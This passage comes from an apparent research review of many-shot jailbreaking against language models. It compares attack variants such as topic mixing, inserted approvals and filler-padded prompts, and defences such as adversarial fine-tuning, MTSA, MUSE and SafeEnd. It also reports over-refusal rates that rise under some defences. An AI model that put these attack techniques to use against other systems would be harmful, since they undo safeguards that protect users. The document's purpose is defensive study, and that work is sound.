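| GLM-4-9B | 34 / 43 | 34 / 42 | 32 / 38 | 36 / 41 | 33 / 35 |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B | 44 / 62 | 45 / 72 | 48 / 73 | 51 / 99 | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1 / 7 | 2 / 9 | 3 / 13 | – | – |

On Llama 3.1, 16 modified examples were almost as effective as 64 plain ones. The gain on Qwen and GLM was much smaller. With 64 examples, Llama's attack success rate was 45% without modifications, 52% with expressions of approval, 47% with corrected refusals and 53% with chosen topics. Using all three modifications together raised it to 74%, a gain of 29 percentage points, compared with 17 for the three separate gains added together.

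The comparison somewhat favours the modified attack, because Ma and colleagues tried four placements for the approvals and corrections and reported the best one. The search for topics also took many extra queries, which an attacker limited to a fixed number of queries might have used for more attempts with the plain version.

### When more examples stop helping

The table also shows success rates falling as prompts grow. Both versions of the attack peaked at 64 examples on Llama 3.1. The plain attack on GLM-4 went from 1% with no examples to 34% with eight and then stayed about the same. Ma and colleagues suggest that models with around eight billion parameters may make poor use of very long prompts, or that Llama 3.1's safety training against long-context attacks may have focused on certain numbers of examples. They also found that the attention each example gives to the ones before it stopped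 rising at about 24 examples, which fits a levelling-off in success rates better than a decline.

The power law can hold even when the success rate falls. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* found the law in the NLL of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The two measures can diverge because the NLL is measured on one prepared answer, whereas the success rate depends on what the model writes, and a model at the limit of its abilities may write something harmless or incoherent.

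Harmful examples can also make an attack less likely to succeed. *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) compared 13 jailbreaks on several models and found that an attack with in-context examples sometimes succeeded less often on GPT-4o mini than the request alone. The paper suggests that so much harmful text may have triggered the model's safety training, though it did not test this.

### Whether the examples need to be harmful

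*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to the in-context learning account. It concludes that a prompt's length matters more than its content, based on attacks on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The attacks were tested on 50 questions that the models refused to answer when asked plainly, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

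To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples, researchers filled the same context window with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful question-answer pairs. The attack's success depended mainly on the prompt's length in tokens. It typically rose at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew and rose again near the maximum length. The number of examples affected only when the fall began. However, each pair in the 2,048-pair prompt had to be about one-sixteenth as long as those in the 128-pair prompt, so it showed the model less. This may hide some of the benefit of using more examples.

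The content of the examples made even less difference. On the Llama models, harmless questions with ordinary answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Continuous prose, meaningless filler text and a single harmless exchange repeated hundreds of times also worked. A model cannot learn harmful behaviour from meaningless text, so in-context learning from harmful examples cannot explain these results. Kim and colleagues think the models instead develop a general tendency to respond.

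But the prompts in these experiments began with a malicious instruction. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction, the models resisted, apart from a rise in the attack's success near the maximum length. The filler may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to a jailbreak that was already in the prompt. Anil and colleagues' basic attack had no such instruction and relied entirely on the examples. Both groups may well be right about their own attack.

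Kim and colleagues found further support for this reading when they repeated the comparison on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. There, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict. Harmless examples worked better only in the instruction-tuned version, which was more resistant than the base model to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Meta reported that it had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking. Perhaps this training taught the model to resist long runs of harmful dialogue and little else. If so, a developer who trains a model only on such dialogues will not protect it against prompts padded with innocent text.

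Anil and colleagues found an advantage in mixing topics, but Kim and colleagues found no consistent one. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference. Theirs came from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones, which a model is less likely to have been trained on. The experiments also tested different things, since Anil and colleagues removed the target's own topic from the examples, which is when variety should matter most. Ma and colleagues, who also generated new examples, partly support Anil and colleagues. Their search kept several topics in the mix for every kind of question, although it favoured a few of them.

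Prompt length alone affects refusals differently across models. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the prompts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably, with some models refusing more often after a certain amount of padding. Task performance also dropped sharply by the time prompts reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models with context windows of more than a million tokens. An attacker who relies on very long prompts may get a model that is less likely to refuse but also less able to help.

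### Attack rates on recent models

Many-shot results for the newest commercial models are hard to find. The closest figures come from *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which tested a few-shot attack on ten OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The attack presents the harmful request as part of a pattern for the model to complete. On average, it succeeded against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 14% to 15% of attempts, GPT-5.1 in 4.2% and GPT-5.4 in 1.7%. It never succeeded against the other six models, which include GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

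The averages understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. Across all variants and repeats, at least one attempt succeeded on every question for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and on three of the five questions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, at least one of 40 attempts would succeed about half the time. The six perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because they rest on only five questions. A model that the attack could defeat on 45% of all harmful questions would still have a 5% chance of resisting it on five random ones.

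Newer models were also not always safer, since GPT-5.2 resisted where the later GPT-5.4 did not. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar reversal with other kinds of jailbreak. Single-message persuasion succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Claude Fable 5, but in 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 97 successes in roughly 100,000 attempts. Attacks that revise the prompt after each failure were the strongest against those two models. None of these was a many-shot attack, but the pattern suggests that an attacker who adjusts the examples after refusals would do better than one who resends the same prompt.

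Attack success rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers judged answers in similar ways. In Ma and colleagues' tests, attacks on Qwen 2.5 with 64 plain examples succeeded 11% of the time according to a model trained to recognise harmful answers, but 42% according to a rule that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Instead of refusing, Qwen had often written something harmless and loosely related to the request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap for attacks in less widely used languages, which succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching and 2.7% according to a stricter evaluator.

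The number of attempts affects the measured success rate as much as the judge does. Ma and colleagues tried each attack three times and counted it as successful if any try worked. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each unmodified harmful request, and even the stricter evaluator found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. If a many-shot attack needs 100 tries to reach a 50% success rate, its examples may therefore have had no effect.

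## Training models to resist many harmful examples

A developer can train a model on many-shot jailbreaks, teaching it to answer the last question properly despite the harmful examples before it. Anil and colleagues tried this on models from the Claude 2.0 family and found that an attacker could still make progress by adding examples. A later project on a small open model had much better results. The two sets of results differ on the slope of the power law, and therefore on whether a long enough prompt always succeeds.

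### A higher intercept and the same slope

Anil and colleagues first tracked the power law during ordinary safety training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on dialogues and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and a separate preference model scores them. Both methods raised the intercept, so the model became less likely to give a harmful answer to a question with no examples before it. But they changed the slope little, and each added example still made the harmful answer more likely.

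A higher intercept still forces the attacker to use more examples. If the floor is zero, the number needed grows as C^(1/α), so raising C by a factor of e (about 2.7) multiplies that number by about seven when α is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when α is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. But a second jailbreak in the same prompt can lower the intercept again. If training doubles C and the second jailbreak halves it, the attacker needs no more examples than before the training, for any α.

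The researchers then trained models on many-shot attacks. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected harmless responses to attacks of up to ten examples, added good responses to prompts whose examples were also good, and tested the model on attacks of up to 30 examples. For RL, they used a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet gone through RL and replaced the usual safety prompts in its training mix with attacks of up to ten examples. They expected the attacks to work at first, so that the model would produce harmful answers and the preference model would give them low scores.

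Both methods again raised the intercept and left the slope roughly unchanged. Devoting up to half of the RL prompts to the attack made no qualitative difference, and K did not change significantly either.

Wei and colleagues' theory of short attacks predicts much the same outcome. Training the model to refuse lowers λ, the weight of the harmful source of answers, which raises the starting level. This training does not necessarily change Δ, which sets how far each harmful example shifts the odds towards that source. To flatten the slope, training would have to teach the model that an assistant's earlier answers in the prompt are poor evidence of what it should say next.

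Part of the rise in the intercept may come from the measure itself. During RL, the NLL of good answers to good prompts also rose, which Anil and colleagues attribute to the model's wording shifting away from the fixed answers in the test. The same shift could lower the probability of the fixed harmful answers without making the model much safer. They ruled out a change in how sharply the model concentrates its probabilities as the main reason for the rise.

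### Training data with invented role tags

Anil and colleagues left open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning might work better. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who had also worked on the Anthropic paper, report one in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples of four kinds:

| Material in the prompt | Length | What the model learned to write |
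|---|---|---|
| An assistant answering harmful questions | 8 to 49 examples | A refusal |
| An assistant insulting the user | 8 to 65 examples | An answer without insults |
| Ordinary conversations about science and everyday life | Varied, up to 40 | The assistant's normal replies |
| Number sequences that follow a rule | A small set | The correct continuation |

Like the maintenance and utility losses in ICLGuard, the last two kinds protect what the developer wants to keep. Unlike Si and colleagues, Ackerman and Panickssery took the conversations from published datasets, used an in-context task with a rule to learn, and did not train the model to match the original model's probabilities.

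Half of the attack prompts used the model's real role tags. The other half put the invented dialogue inside a single user message, with made-up tags such as "(Assistant)" that the researchers drew at random from a set of plausible ones. This imitates an attack on a service that strips the real tags from user messages. Prompts that kept the same made-up tags throughout worked about as well as prompts that changed them along the way.

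Training updated all the model's weights in one pass through the data, at a hundredth of the learning rate that Si and colleagues used. For attack prompts, the loss covered only the final reply, so the model was never trained to write the harmful answers in the examples.

To measure the effect, Ackerman and Panickssery built attacks on 100 target questions with zero to 48 examples, adding two at a time to the same prompt. They tested new items from the two attack sources used in training, harmful questions ("Harmful1") and insults, and two further sets of harmful questions from other sources ("Harmful2" and "Harmful3"). They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the NLL per token. Their endpoints fit a line in which the slope is the change for each doubling of the number of examples:

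| Attack | Slope before, made-up tags | Slope after, made-up tags | Intercept before → after, made-up tags | Slope after, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 → 0.10 | −0.011 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003 | +0.003 | 0.18 → 0.21 | +0.010 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007 | +0.001 | 0.19 → 0.18 | +0.002 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | 0.37 → 0.37 | +0.001 |

A negative slope means the attack gets stronger as the attacker adds examples. Training removed the negative slope on three of the four sets, while the intercepts hardly moved on two of them and rose slightly on the others. Anil and colleagues found nearly the reverse. With real tags, the slope on insults went from −0.013 to about zero.

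Harmful1 is the exception. Its slope roughly halved but stayed negative under both kinds of tag. This is surprising because Harmful1 is one of the two sources the model trained on, yet the two unfamiliar sets did better. Before training, its slope was the steepest among the attacks with made-up tags, so it may have needed a larger change.

A flatter line could come from a smaller α or a higher floor K, since raising K flattens the logarithm of the NLL even when α stays the same. A straight-line fit doesn't show which changed, but either change would help the defender. Neither explains the positive slopes, because a falling power law cannot describe an NLL that rises with the number of examples. On the sets with positive slopes, a long run of harmful examples seems to have become a cue to refuse.

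### Replies after 48 examples

The slopes look tiny, probably because they average over every token of a long answer, and the examples matter most for how the answer begins. The model's actual replies changed far more. Ackerman and Panickssery had the model write one reply to each question at the longest prompt length, which was 28 examples for Harmful3 and 48 for the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo then judged whether each reply was appropriate. The share that passed, in per cent, with Claude's verdict first and GPT-4's second, was:

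| Attack | Real tags, before | Real tags, after | Made-up tags, before | Made-up tags, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 56 / 54 | 98 / 98 | 99 / 99 | 98 / 97 |
| Harmful2 | 71 / 71 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Harmful3 | 79 / 78 | 96 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 |
| Insults | 4 / 3 | 100 / 97 | 27 / 46 | 99 / 98 |

With real tags, the untrained model insulted nearly every user and answered up to 46% of the harmful questions. After training, at most 4% of its replies failed on any set.

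Forcing the attacker to use made-up tags was enough to stop the attack on all three sets of harmful questions. It did much less against insults, though the two judges differed by 19 points on how much less. A service that can strip tags from user messages would therefore gain little from this training against harmful questions at 48 examples, but a great deal against insults. Training changes the model's weights, so it also protects a model that other people host, at least until one of them fine-tunes the protection away.

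The finding that made-up tags help the defender conflicts with earlier work by Anil and colleagues, who also used insults. In that work, swapping, translating or renaming the tags seemed to help the attacker. Llama 3.1 may have learned to distrust anything inside a user message, or the difference may lie in the format, since Ackerman and Panickssery put the whole fake dialogue into one message and drew new tags for each prompt. A developer would have to test the effect on a given model before relying on it.

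Combining the two defences improved the NLL somewhat. For insults at 48 examples, its logarithm was 0.29 with made-up tags alone, 0.36 with training alone and 0.39 with both. In the judged replies, the combination improved on training alone by at most four points on any set, since training alone had already removed nearly all the failures.

The trained model also resisted attacks shorter than those used in its training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained it on prompts with at least eight examples, but with four insulting examples, 98% of its replies were appropriate, up from 58% before training. ICLGuard, by contrast, weakened when a user cut the demonstrations from 16 to four. The only hint of a similar gap is on Harmful3, where Claude passed all of the trained model's replies with no examples, 93% with four and 96% with 28. That dip may be chance, given the many comparisons and the 100 questions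 in each test.

The model gave one reply to each question and chose the most probable token at every step. So these figures are weak evidence of how well an attacker would do by sending the same prompt repeatedly to a service that samples its answers.

### Why the two results differ

Length is the most obvious difference. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested at up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested at up to 48, so they never tested attacks longer than those used in training. Their results show that training can flatten the slope over the lengths it covers, but not that even longer prompts would stop helping attackers. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because training also failed to flatten the slope that Anil and colleagues measured for prompts with fewer than ten examples.

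The models were also at different stages of training when the experiments began. Anthropic's RL experiment started with a model that had not yet gone through RL. Llama 3.1 was already a finished assistant, and Meta had reported fine-tuning it against many-shot jailbreaking. The new training may have strengthened resistance that Llama 3.1 already had, and the same 4,000 examples might be less effective on a model without it.

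Because the made-up tags give the same misbehaving assistant dozens of different names, the model can't learn to reject just one particular format. It has to learn something more general, such as that a dialogue pasted into a user's message is no guide to how it should behave. However, half of the attack prompts used the real tags, which look exactly like the model's own earlier turns, and the defence worked on those too. In those cases, the model must have relied on what the assistant said. Showing how much the varied tags contribute would require training one version with them and another without them on otherwise identical data, which nobody has done.

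### Teaching the model which words are its own

In one experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also counted the fake assistant's harmful replies towards the loss, after a certain number of examples. This trains the model to predict that the fake assistant will keep misbehaving while the real one does not, which should sharpen the distinction between them. The slopes became much flatter, and the model's replies and other abilities still looked good. They still abandoned the method because they thought there was too great a risk that a model trained to predict harmful answers would learn to give them.

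The result fits the idea that the slope depends on whether the model treats the examples as its own behaviour. It is also a reason for caution about using the slope as a measure, because the method that did so well on it was the one its inventors considered too dangerous to use.

They also tried adding a vector to the model's internal representation of each token to mark directly whether the user or the assistant had written it. Some of the vectors came from contrasts inside the model, such as the difference between its responses to the two real tags. Others were random directions or ones that the model learned during fine-tuning. When they applied the vectors to the finished model, weak ones had no effect, and strong ones disrupted ordinary use of the prompt along with the attack. Fine-tuning the model together with the vectors never reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

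In a last attempt, they first taught the model what the vectors meant, for instance by having it repeat only those random tokens marked as the assistant's. The model learned this perfectly and could do closely related exercises, but the skill did not help it refuse many-shot jailbreaks. Evidently, a model can identify who wrote a piece of text without this affecting whether it imitates the text.

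### What the model kept and lost

A defence against harmful examples could damage a model's ability to learn from harmless ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a parity task, in which each example pairs a string of 16 ones and zeros with a matching string of the words for even and odd. The prompt contains no instructions, so the model must infer the rule. The trained model did as well as the original with one to 64 examples.

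That is better evidence than ICLGuard's, because parity requires task learning, while a model can classify sentiment and news topics through task recognition alone. But the training data included number sequences that follow a rule, which are fairly similar to parity. A test on translation or on classification with arbitrary labels would better show whether in-context learning as a whole survived.

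The trained model also scored as well as the original on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that tests conversation and instruction-following. The researchers then tested both models on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look dangerous from OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. The trained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and at least as many of the harmful ones. Training on ordinary conversations probably helped, but the researchers report no version trained without them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

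In long, ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies to the trained model's when they saw them side by side. Examples suggest that they preferred the original's formatting and detail. When asked how to reduce the risk of diabetes, the original model gave a formatted list with details such as 150 minutes of exercise a week, while the trained model wrote two plain sentences. The trained model seems to have picked up the style of the conversations it trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that a larger and more varied training set would fix this.

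They also report that the trained model was as likely as the original to give an appropriate reply when the judges saw one reply at a time, but the results are less reassuring. On continuations of real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, the share of appropriate replies fell from 93% to 88% with Claude as the judge and from 78% to 69% with GPT-4. Neither drop is statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true drops could be as large as 13 and 21 points. On each of the other three sets of harmless conversations, the share fell by one point with both judges.

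One improvement was that the judges preferred the trained model's refusals to the original's when a harmful request followed a long conversation in which the assistant had properly refused a series of others. The original model tended to decline with a stock phrase, while the trained model gave a reason and often suggested something it could help with.

### Two methods for multi-turn attacks

Other training methods target attacks that unfold over a conversation, and two of them have results on many-shot prompts. MTSA uses reinforcement learning from human feedback on multi-turn safety data, and MUSE uses direct preference optimization. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, used them as comparisons for SafeEnd, a defence of their own that adds a refusal to the prompt. With LlamaGuard-3, a model trained to recognise unsafe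 text, as the judge, the success rates of the many-shot attack were as follows, in per cent:

| Model and requests | No defence | MTSA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 63.5 | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 74.8 | 32.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench | 39.5 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AdvBench | 43.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 |

Both methods more than halved the attack's success rate, but it still worked on about a quarter to a third of requests to Llama. With Ackerman and Panickssery's training, at most 4% of the same model's replies were inappropriate. The questions, examples and judges differed, so the size of the gap means little. Still, a developer worried about many-shot attacks would do well to include them in the training data instead of relying on training with other kinds of conversation to protect the model.

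Several oddities in the figures are reason for caution. Chen and colleagues label them as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere say that Llama reached 63.5% at 64 examples and that Qwen rose from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. The undefended rates may therefore be peaks, and it is unclear how many examples the tests of MTSA and MUSE used. Ma and colleagues, who also attacked Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, never got a success rate above 45% with the plain attack.

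The reductions are also remarkably even. On Llama, Chen and colleagues tested four attacks on each of the two sets of requests. These were the plain many-shot attack, Ma and colleagues' modified version of it, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, and one in which other models adapt the conversation as it goes. MUSE cut the success rate by between 59% and 61% in all eight cases, and MTSA by between 55% and 58%. Training on multi-turn conversations would probably do more against some of these attacks than others, so until somebody repeats the measurement, the ranking of the methods is more believable than the exact numbers.

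Both methods reduced some of the model's abilities. On Llama, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.1% to 74.8% with MTSA and to 75.8% with MUSE. Scores on two long-document tests fell by between 1.6 and 2.6 points. Training took 5.5 hours for MTSA and 4.2 hours for MUSE.

MUSE also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, which contains safe requests that resemble harmful ones, and OKTest, which contains everyday questions. On Llama, the rate rose from 9% to 28% on XSTest and from 8% to 17% on OKTest. On Qwen, it rose from 19.3% to 25.6% on XSTest and from 1.6% to 11.6% on OKTest. They give no over-refusal figures for MTSA. The parity-tested model refused fewer harmless requests after training, which suggests that over-refusal depends on the training recipe and that a model can learn to resist the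 attack without refusing more harmless requests.

### Beyond 48 examples

The slope on Harmful1 stayed negative, so a long enough prompt might still defeat the trained model. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on that set begin when the NLL per token is around 1.0, where its logarithm is zero. At 48 examples, the trained model's logarithm was 0.03. If it kept falling by 0.011 or 0.013 with each doubling of the number of examples, it would reach zero at roughly 240 to 320 examples. Their own estimate is about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

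This projection rests on an uncertain threshold. When the untrained model faced made-up tags, its logarithm at 48 examples was −0.06, already past the assumed threshold, yet 99% of its replies were appropriate. If jailbreaks began only at −0.06, the same slopes would put the breaking point between about 5,800 and 14,000 examples. Shifting the threshold by 0.06 can therefore move the estimate from hundreds of examples to thousands, so it is not much use for deciding how long a prompt to allow. The line may also not stay straight.

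Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and describe 32,000 tokens as about four times that. But Kim and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues list a limit of 8,000 for the older Llama 3. The 8,192-token limit therefore seems to have come from the experiment's set-up, not the model. If so, a prompt with 256 examples would fit easily, and anyone with the trained weights could check the projection directly.

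Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slopes might turn downwards in longer prompts, but argue against this because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope as prompts grew to hundreds of examples. However, the models in that study lacked the new training. Their curves kept falling, which is no reason to expect that a curve flattened by training up to 49 or 65 examples will stay flat at 500. Ackerman and Panickssery also suggest that training on longer attacks could repair any weakness, which is plausible but would require more compute for every training example.

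The content of a long prompt may matter as well as its length. Kim and colleagues got Llama 3.1 to answer harmful questions by placing them after long runs of harmless exchanges or filler text. In the training data described above, harmful examples were always followed by a proper reply, and harmless conversations by ordinary help. Neither the training data nor the tests included a long harmless history that ended with a harmful request.

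### Short training attacks and longer test attacks

Training on prompts with hundreds of examples takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to know how much protection training on shorter ones gives. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied this for adversarial suffixes, the optimised strings that an attacker adds to a harmful request. They conclude that to resist a suffix of length M, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length grows as the square root of M.

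They used adversarial training, which searches for a suffix that makes the current model comply and then trains the model to refuse the request with that suffix attached. With weight w on safety, the loss is

L = w · [−log p(refusal | request + suffix)] + (1 − w) · [−log p(answer | ordinary instruction)]

Searching for suffixes is slow, and longer ones take longer to find. Training took 18 to 20 hours with 50-token suffixes and 12 to 14 hours with 20-token ones.

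The theoretical argument uses a much simpler model than a chatbot, a one-layer transformer with linear attention that learns linear regression from N examples in its prompt. An attacker appends M further examples and shifts each input by up to a fixed distance, so as to make the prediction for the final input as wrong as possible. After training against M_train altered examples, the model's error against M_test of them is at most

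O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of features in each input. The last term depends on the ratio √M_test / M_train, raised to the fourth power. If the attack becomes 100 times longer, training attacks only ten times longer keep the term the same size.

This setting involves examples in a prompt, so it looks closer to many-shot jailbreaking than the suffix experiments do, but it differs in two important ways. The attacker shifts the inputs and leaves their original labels in place, whereas the harm in a jailbreak example lies in the answer. The proof also assumes that the altered examples don't greatly outnumber the N clean ones, while in a basic many-shot attack every example is harmful.

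Fu and colleagues tested the rule by training five open models of seven or eight billion parameters with suffixes of five to 50 tokens, then attacking them with suffixes of five to 120 tokens. When the attack used the same search method as the training, its success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on every model, with correlations above 0.7, where M_test is the length of the attack suffix and M_train is the length of the training suffix. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case.

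The relation was less consistent for other methods of finding suffixes. On Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.26 for one method and zero for another, and neither was statistically significant. For two further methods, the training worked so well that attack success rates were mostly near zero, leaving little variation to correlate.

Two attacks that use no suffix are a better test of how well this training generalises. The success rate of DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, fell from 76% to zero on Vicuna once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, fell from 84% to 53% with five-token suffixes. Longer suffixes did not reduce it further, and it was still 55% with 50-token ones.

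Under the square-root rule, a long enough attack can still get past a model trained on short ones, because the bound grows with the square of M_test if M_train stays fixed. This is consistent with the results of Anil and colleagues, whose model trained on ten examples kept getting less resistant as the attack grew to 30. The rule also offers hope that training length could grow more slowly than attack length. Testing that for harmful examples would mean training copies of one model on attacks capped at, say, 8, 16, 32 and 64 examples and attacking each with up to several hundred. No published study appears to have done this.

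## Defences that change the prompt instead of the weights

Training a model to resist harmful examples requires access to its weights, and training on long attacks takes a lot of compute. A developer who runs the model as a service receives every prompt before the model does, and can add text to the prompt or have a second model screen it. These measures are simpler than training, so training is worth the effort only where it achieves something they don't.

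### Refusals at the start of the prompt

Wei and colleagues turned their few-shot attack into a defence, which they call In-Context Defense. The developer collects a few harmful requests, puts them to the model without any jailbreak and saves the refusals. These exchanges then go in front of whatever the user sends. In the mixture theory that the researchers used to explain the attack, the following number of refusals is enough to bring the model's risk within ε of the safe source's:

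k = (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

This is the attacker's formula with λ, the weight of the harmful source, replaced by 1 − λ. If λ is 0.001, the middle term is about 0.001 for the defender and 6.9 for the attacker, so with Δ = 1 the defender needs about seven fewer examples. The experiments accordingly used only one or two refusals.

When adversarial suffixes had been optimised on other models, adding two example refusals to the prompt cut the attack success rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna-7B and from 21% to zero on Llama-2. The refusals helped much less when the attacker optimised the suffix with them already in the prompt. On Vicuna, that attack succeeded 95% of the time without the defence and 75% with it.

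Harmful examples are an awkward opponent for this defence, because the attacker uses the same tool and can use more of it. The success rates on Vicuna, in per cent, were:

| Refusals in front | 1 harmful example | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| One | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| Two | 1 | 36 | 56 |

With two refusals in the prompt, ten harmful examples worked about as well as six would have without refusals, judging by the undefended scores for fewer and more than six examples. Adding the second refusal never lowered the score by more than three points.

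The refusals do little against longer attacks. Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals by Claude 2.0 in front of an attack with 205 examples, and the success rate on questions about deception fell only from 61% to 54%. More refusals might have helped, but the researchers thought it impractical for a defender to keep matching the length of the attack. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with ten refusals on Llama 3.1 8B, where the success rate on HarmBench fell from 63.5% to 55.0%.

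With two refusals in the prompt, Vicuna ran about 2% slower and its MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 6.68 to 6.59. Wei and colleagues also say that, unlike filters, the defence does not lead the model to reject harmless prompts. Their evidence for this is weak, since MT-Bench and the language tasks they used contain few requests that an overcautious model would mistake for harmful ones.

### A warning on each side

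Anil and colleagues had far more success with plain instructions. Their Cautionary Warning Defense adds a paragraph before the user's prompt, telling the model that the question may be a trick and that it is free to refuse. A one-line reminder follows the question. On the same test, with 205 examples, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The rate was also low with fewer examples.

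Anthropic's plain-language account reports that one of the methods involving "classification and modification of the prompt" cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% "in one case". That figure comes from this test, which used only the added warnings, with no classifier. In a real service, a classifier would presumably decide which prompts get the warning, much as Anthropic had been detecting questions about elections and adding context to them.

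A drop from 61% to 2% is large, but it comes from one model and one category of harm, and the attack was not designed to overcome the warning. The researchers did not test the two warnings separately, and they left measuring the effect on the model's usefulness to later work. The refusals in the comparison all came before the attack, while the closing reminder came after it, so the difference between 54% and 2% may be due as much to position as to wording.

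### One refusal after the question

Wei and colleagues had suggested in passing that refusals could be placed after a conversation instead of before it. Chen and colleagues propose a defence, SafeEnd, that does this with a single exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. SafeEnd adds this same exchange after every prompt. If C is the attacker's set of examples, x the question and S the added exchange, the model reads (C, x, S) before it replies.

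Position made an enormous difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates of the many-shot attack and of Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, were as follows, in per cent:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Before the examples | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
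| Among the examples | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| After the question | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of Ma and colleagues' modified attack on AdvBench from 96.0% to 4.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had less room to improve, since plain many-shot attacks succeeded on only about 10% of requests to each model without SafeEnd. With SafeEnd, they succeeded on between 4.0% and 4.5%.

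The undefended rates, like the figures for MTSA and MUSE, are labelled as results for 32 examples, but the label is doubtful and the rates may be peaks from longer attacks. If so, the benefit at 32 examples is real but overstated. SafeEnd kept the rate at or below about 3.5% on Qwen and 4.2% on Llama at every length from 32 to 256 examples, so on Qwen the drop at 32 examples would be from 22.0%, not 39.5%, to about 3.5% or less. A smaller discrepancy is that the text gives the average over all the attacks on Llama as 2.8%, while the individual results average 2.3%.

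SafeEnd had only slight side effects. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its scores on two long-document tests fell by 0.4 and 0.2 points. Its refusals of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in XSTest rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. Qwen's refusals of everyday questions doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. If these results hold up, SafeEnd will be hard for training to beat on a hosted model, since both training methods in the comparison let the attack succeed more often and did more damage to ordinary performance.

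### Drift inside the model

Chen and colleagues developed SafeEnd by studying how harmful examples affect a model's internal state. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before one harmful question and recorded the model's representation of the last token. They then reduced these representations to two dimensions, chosen to capture the main variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the question's representation lay among those of the harmful prompts. It moved further away with each increase in the number of examples, and at 16 it lay wholly on the harmless side. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both showed this activation drift.

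Drift toward the harmless side is not enough to make a model comply. With 32 examples, the attack on Qwen succeeded only 22.0% of the time, even though the question already appeared on the harmless side after 16. Either the two dimensions miss something that still triggers refusals, or the state of the last token has less effect on whether the model refuses than the picture implies.

The cause of the drift is also uncertain. The reference prompts were short and had no text before them, so any long text before the question might shift its representation. This is plausible because Kim and colleagues weakened Llama's refusals with harmless exchanges and filler. Repeating the measurement with harmless examples of the same length would show how much of the drift comes from harmful content, but the results don't include this comparison.

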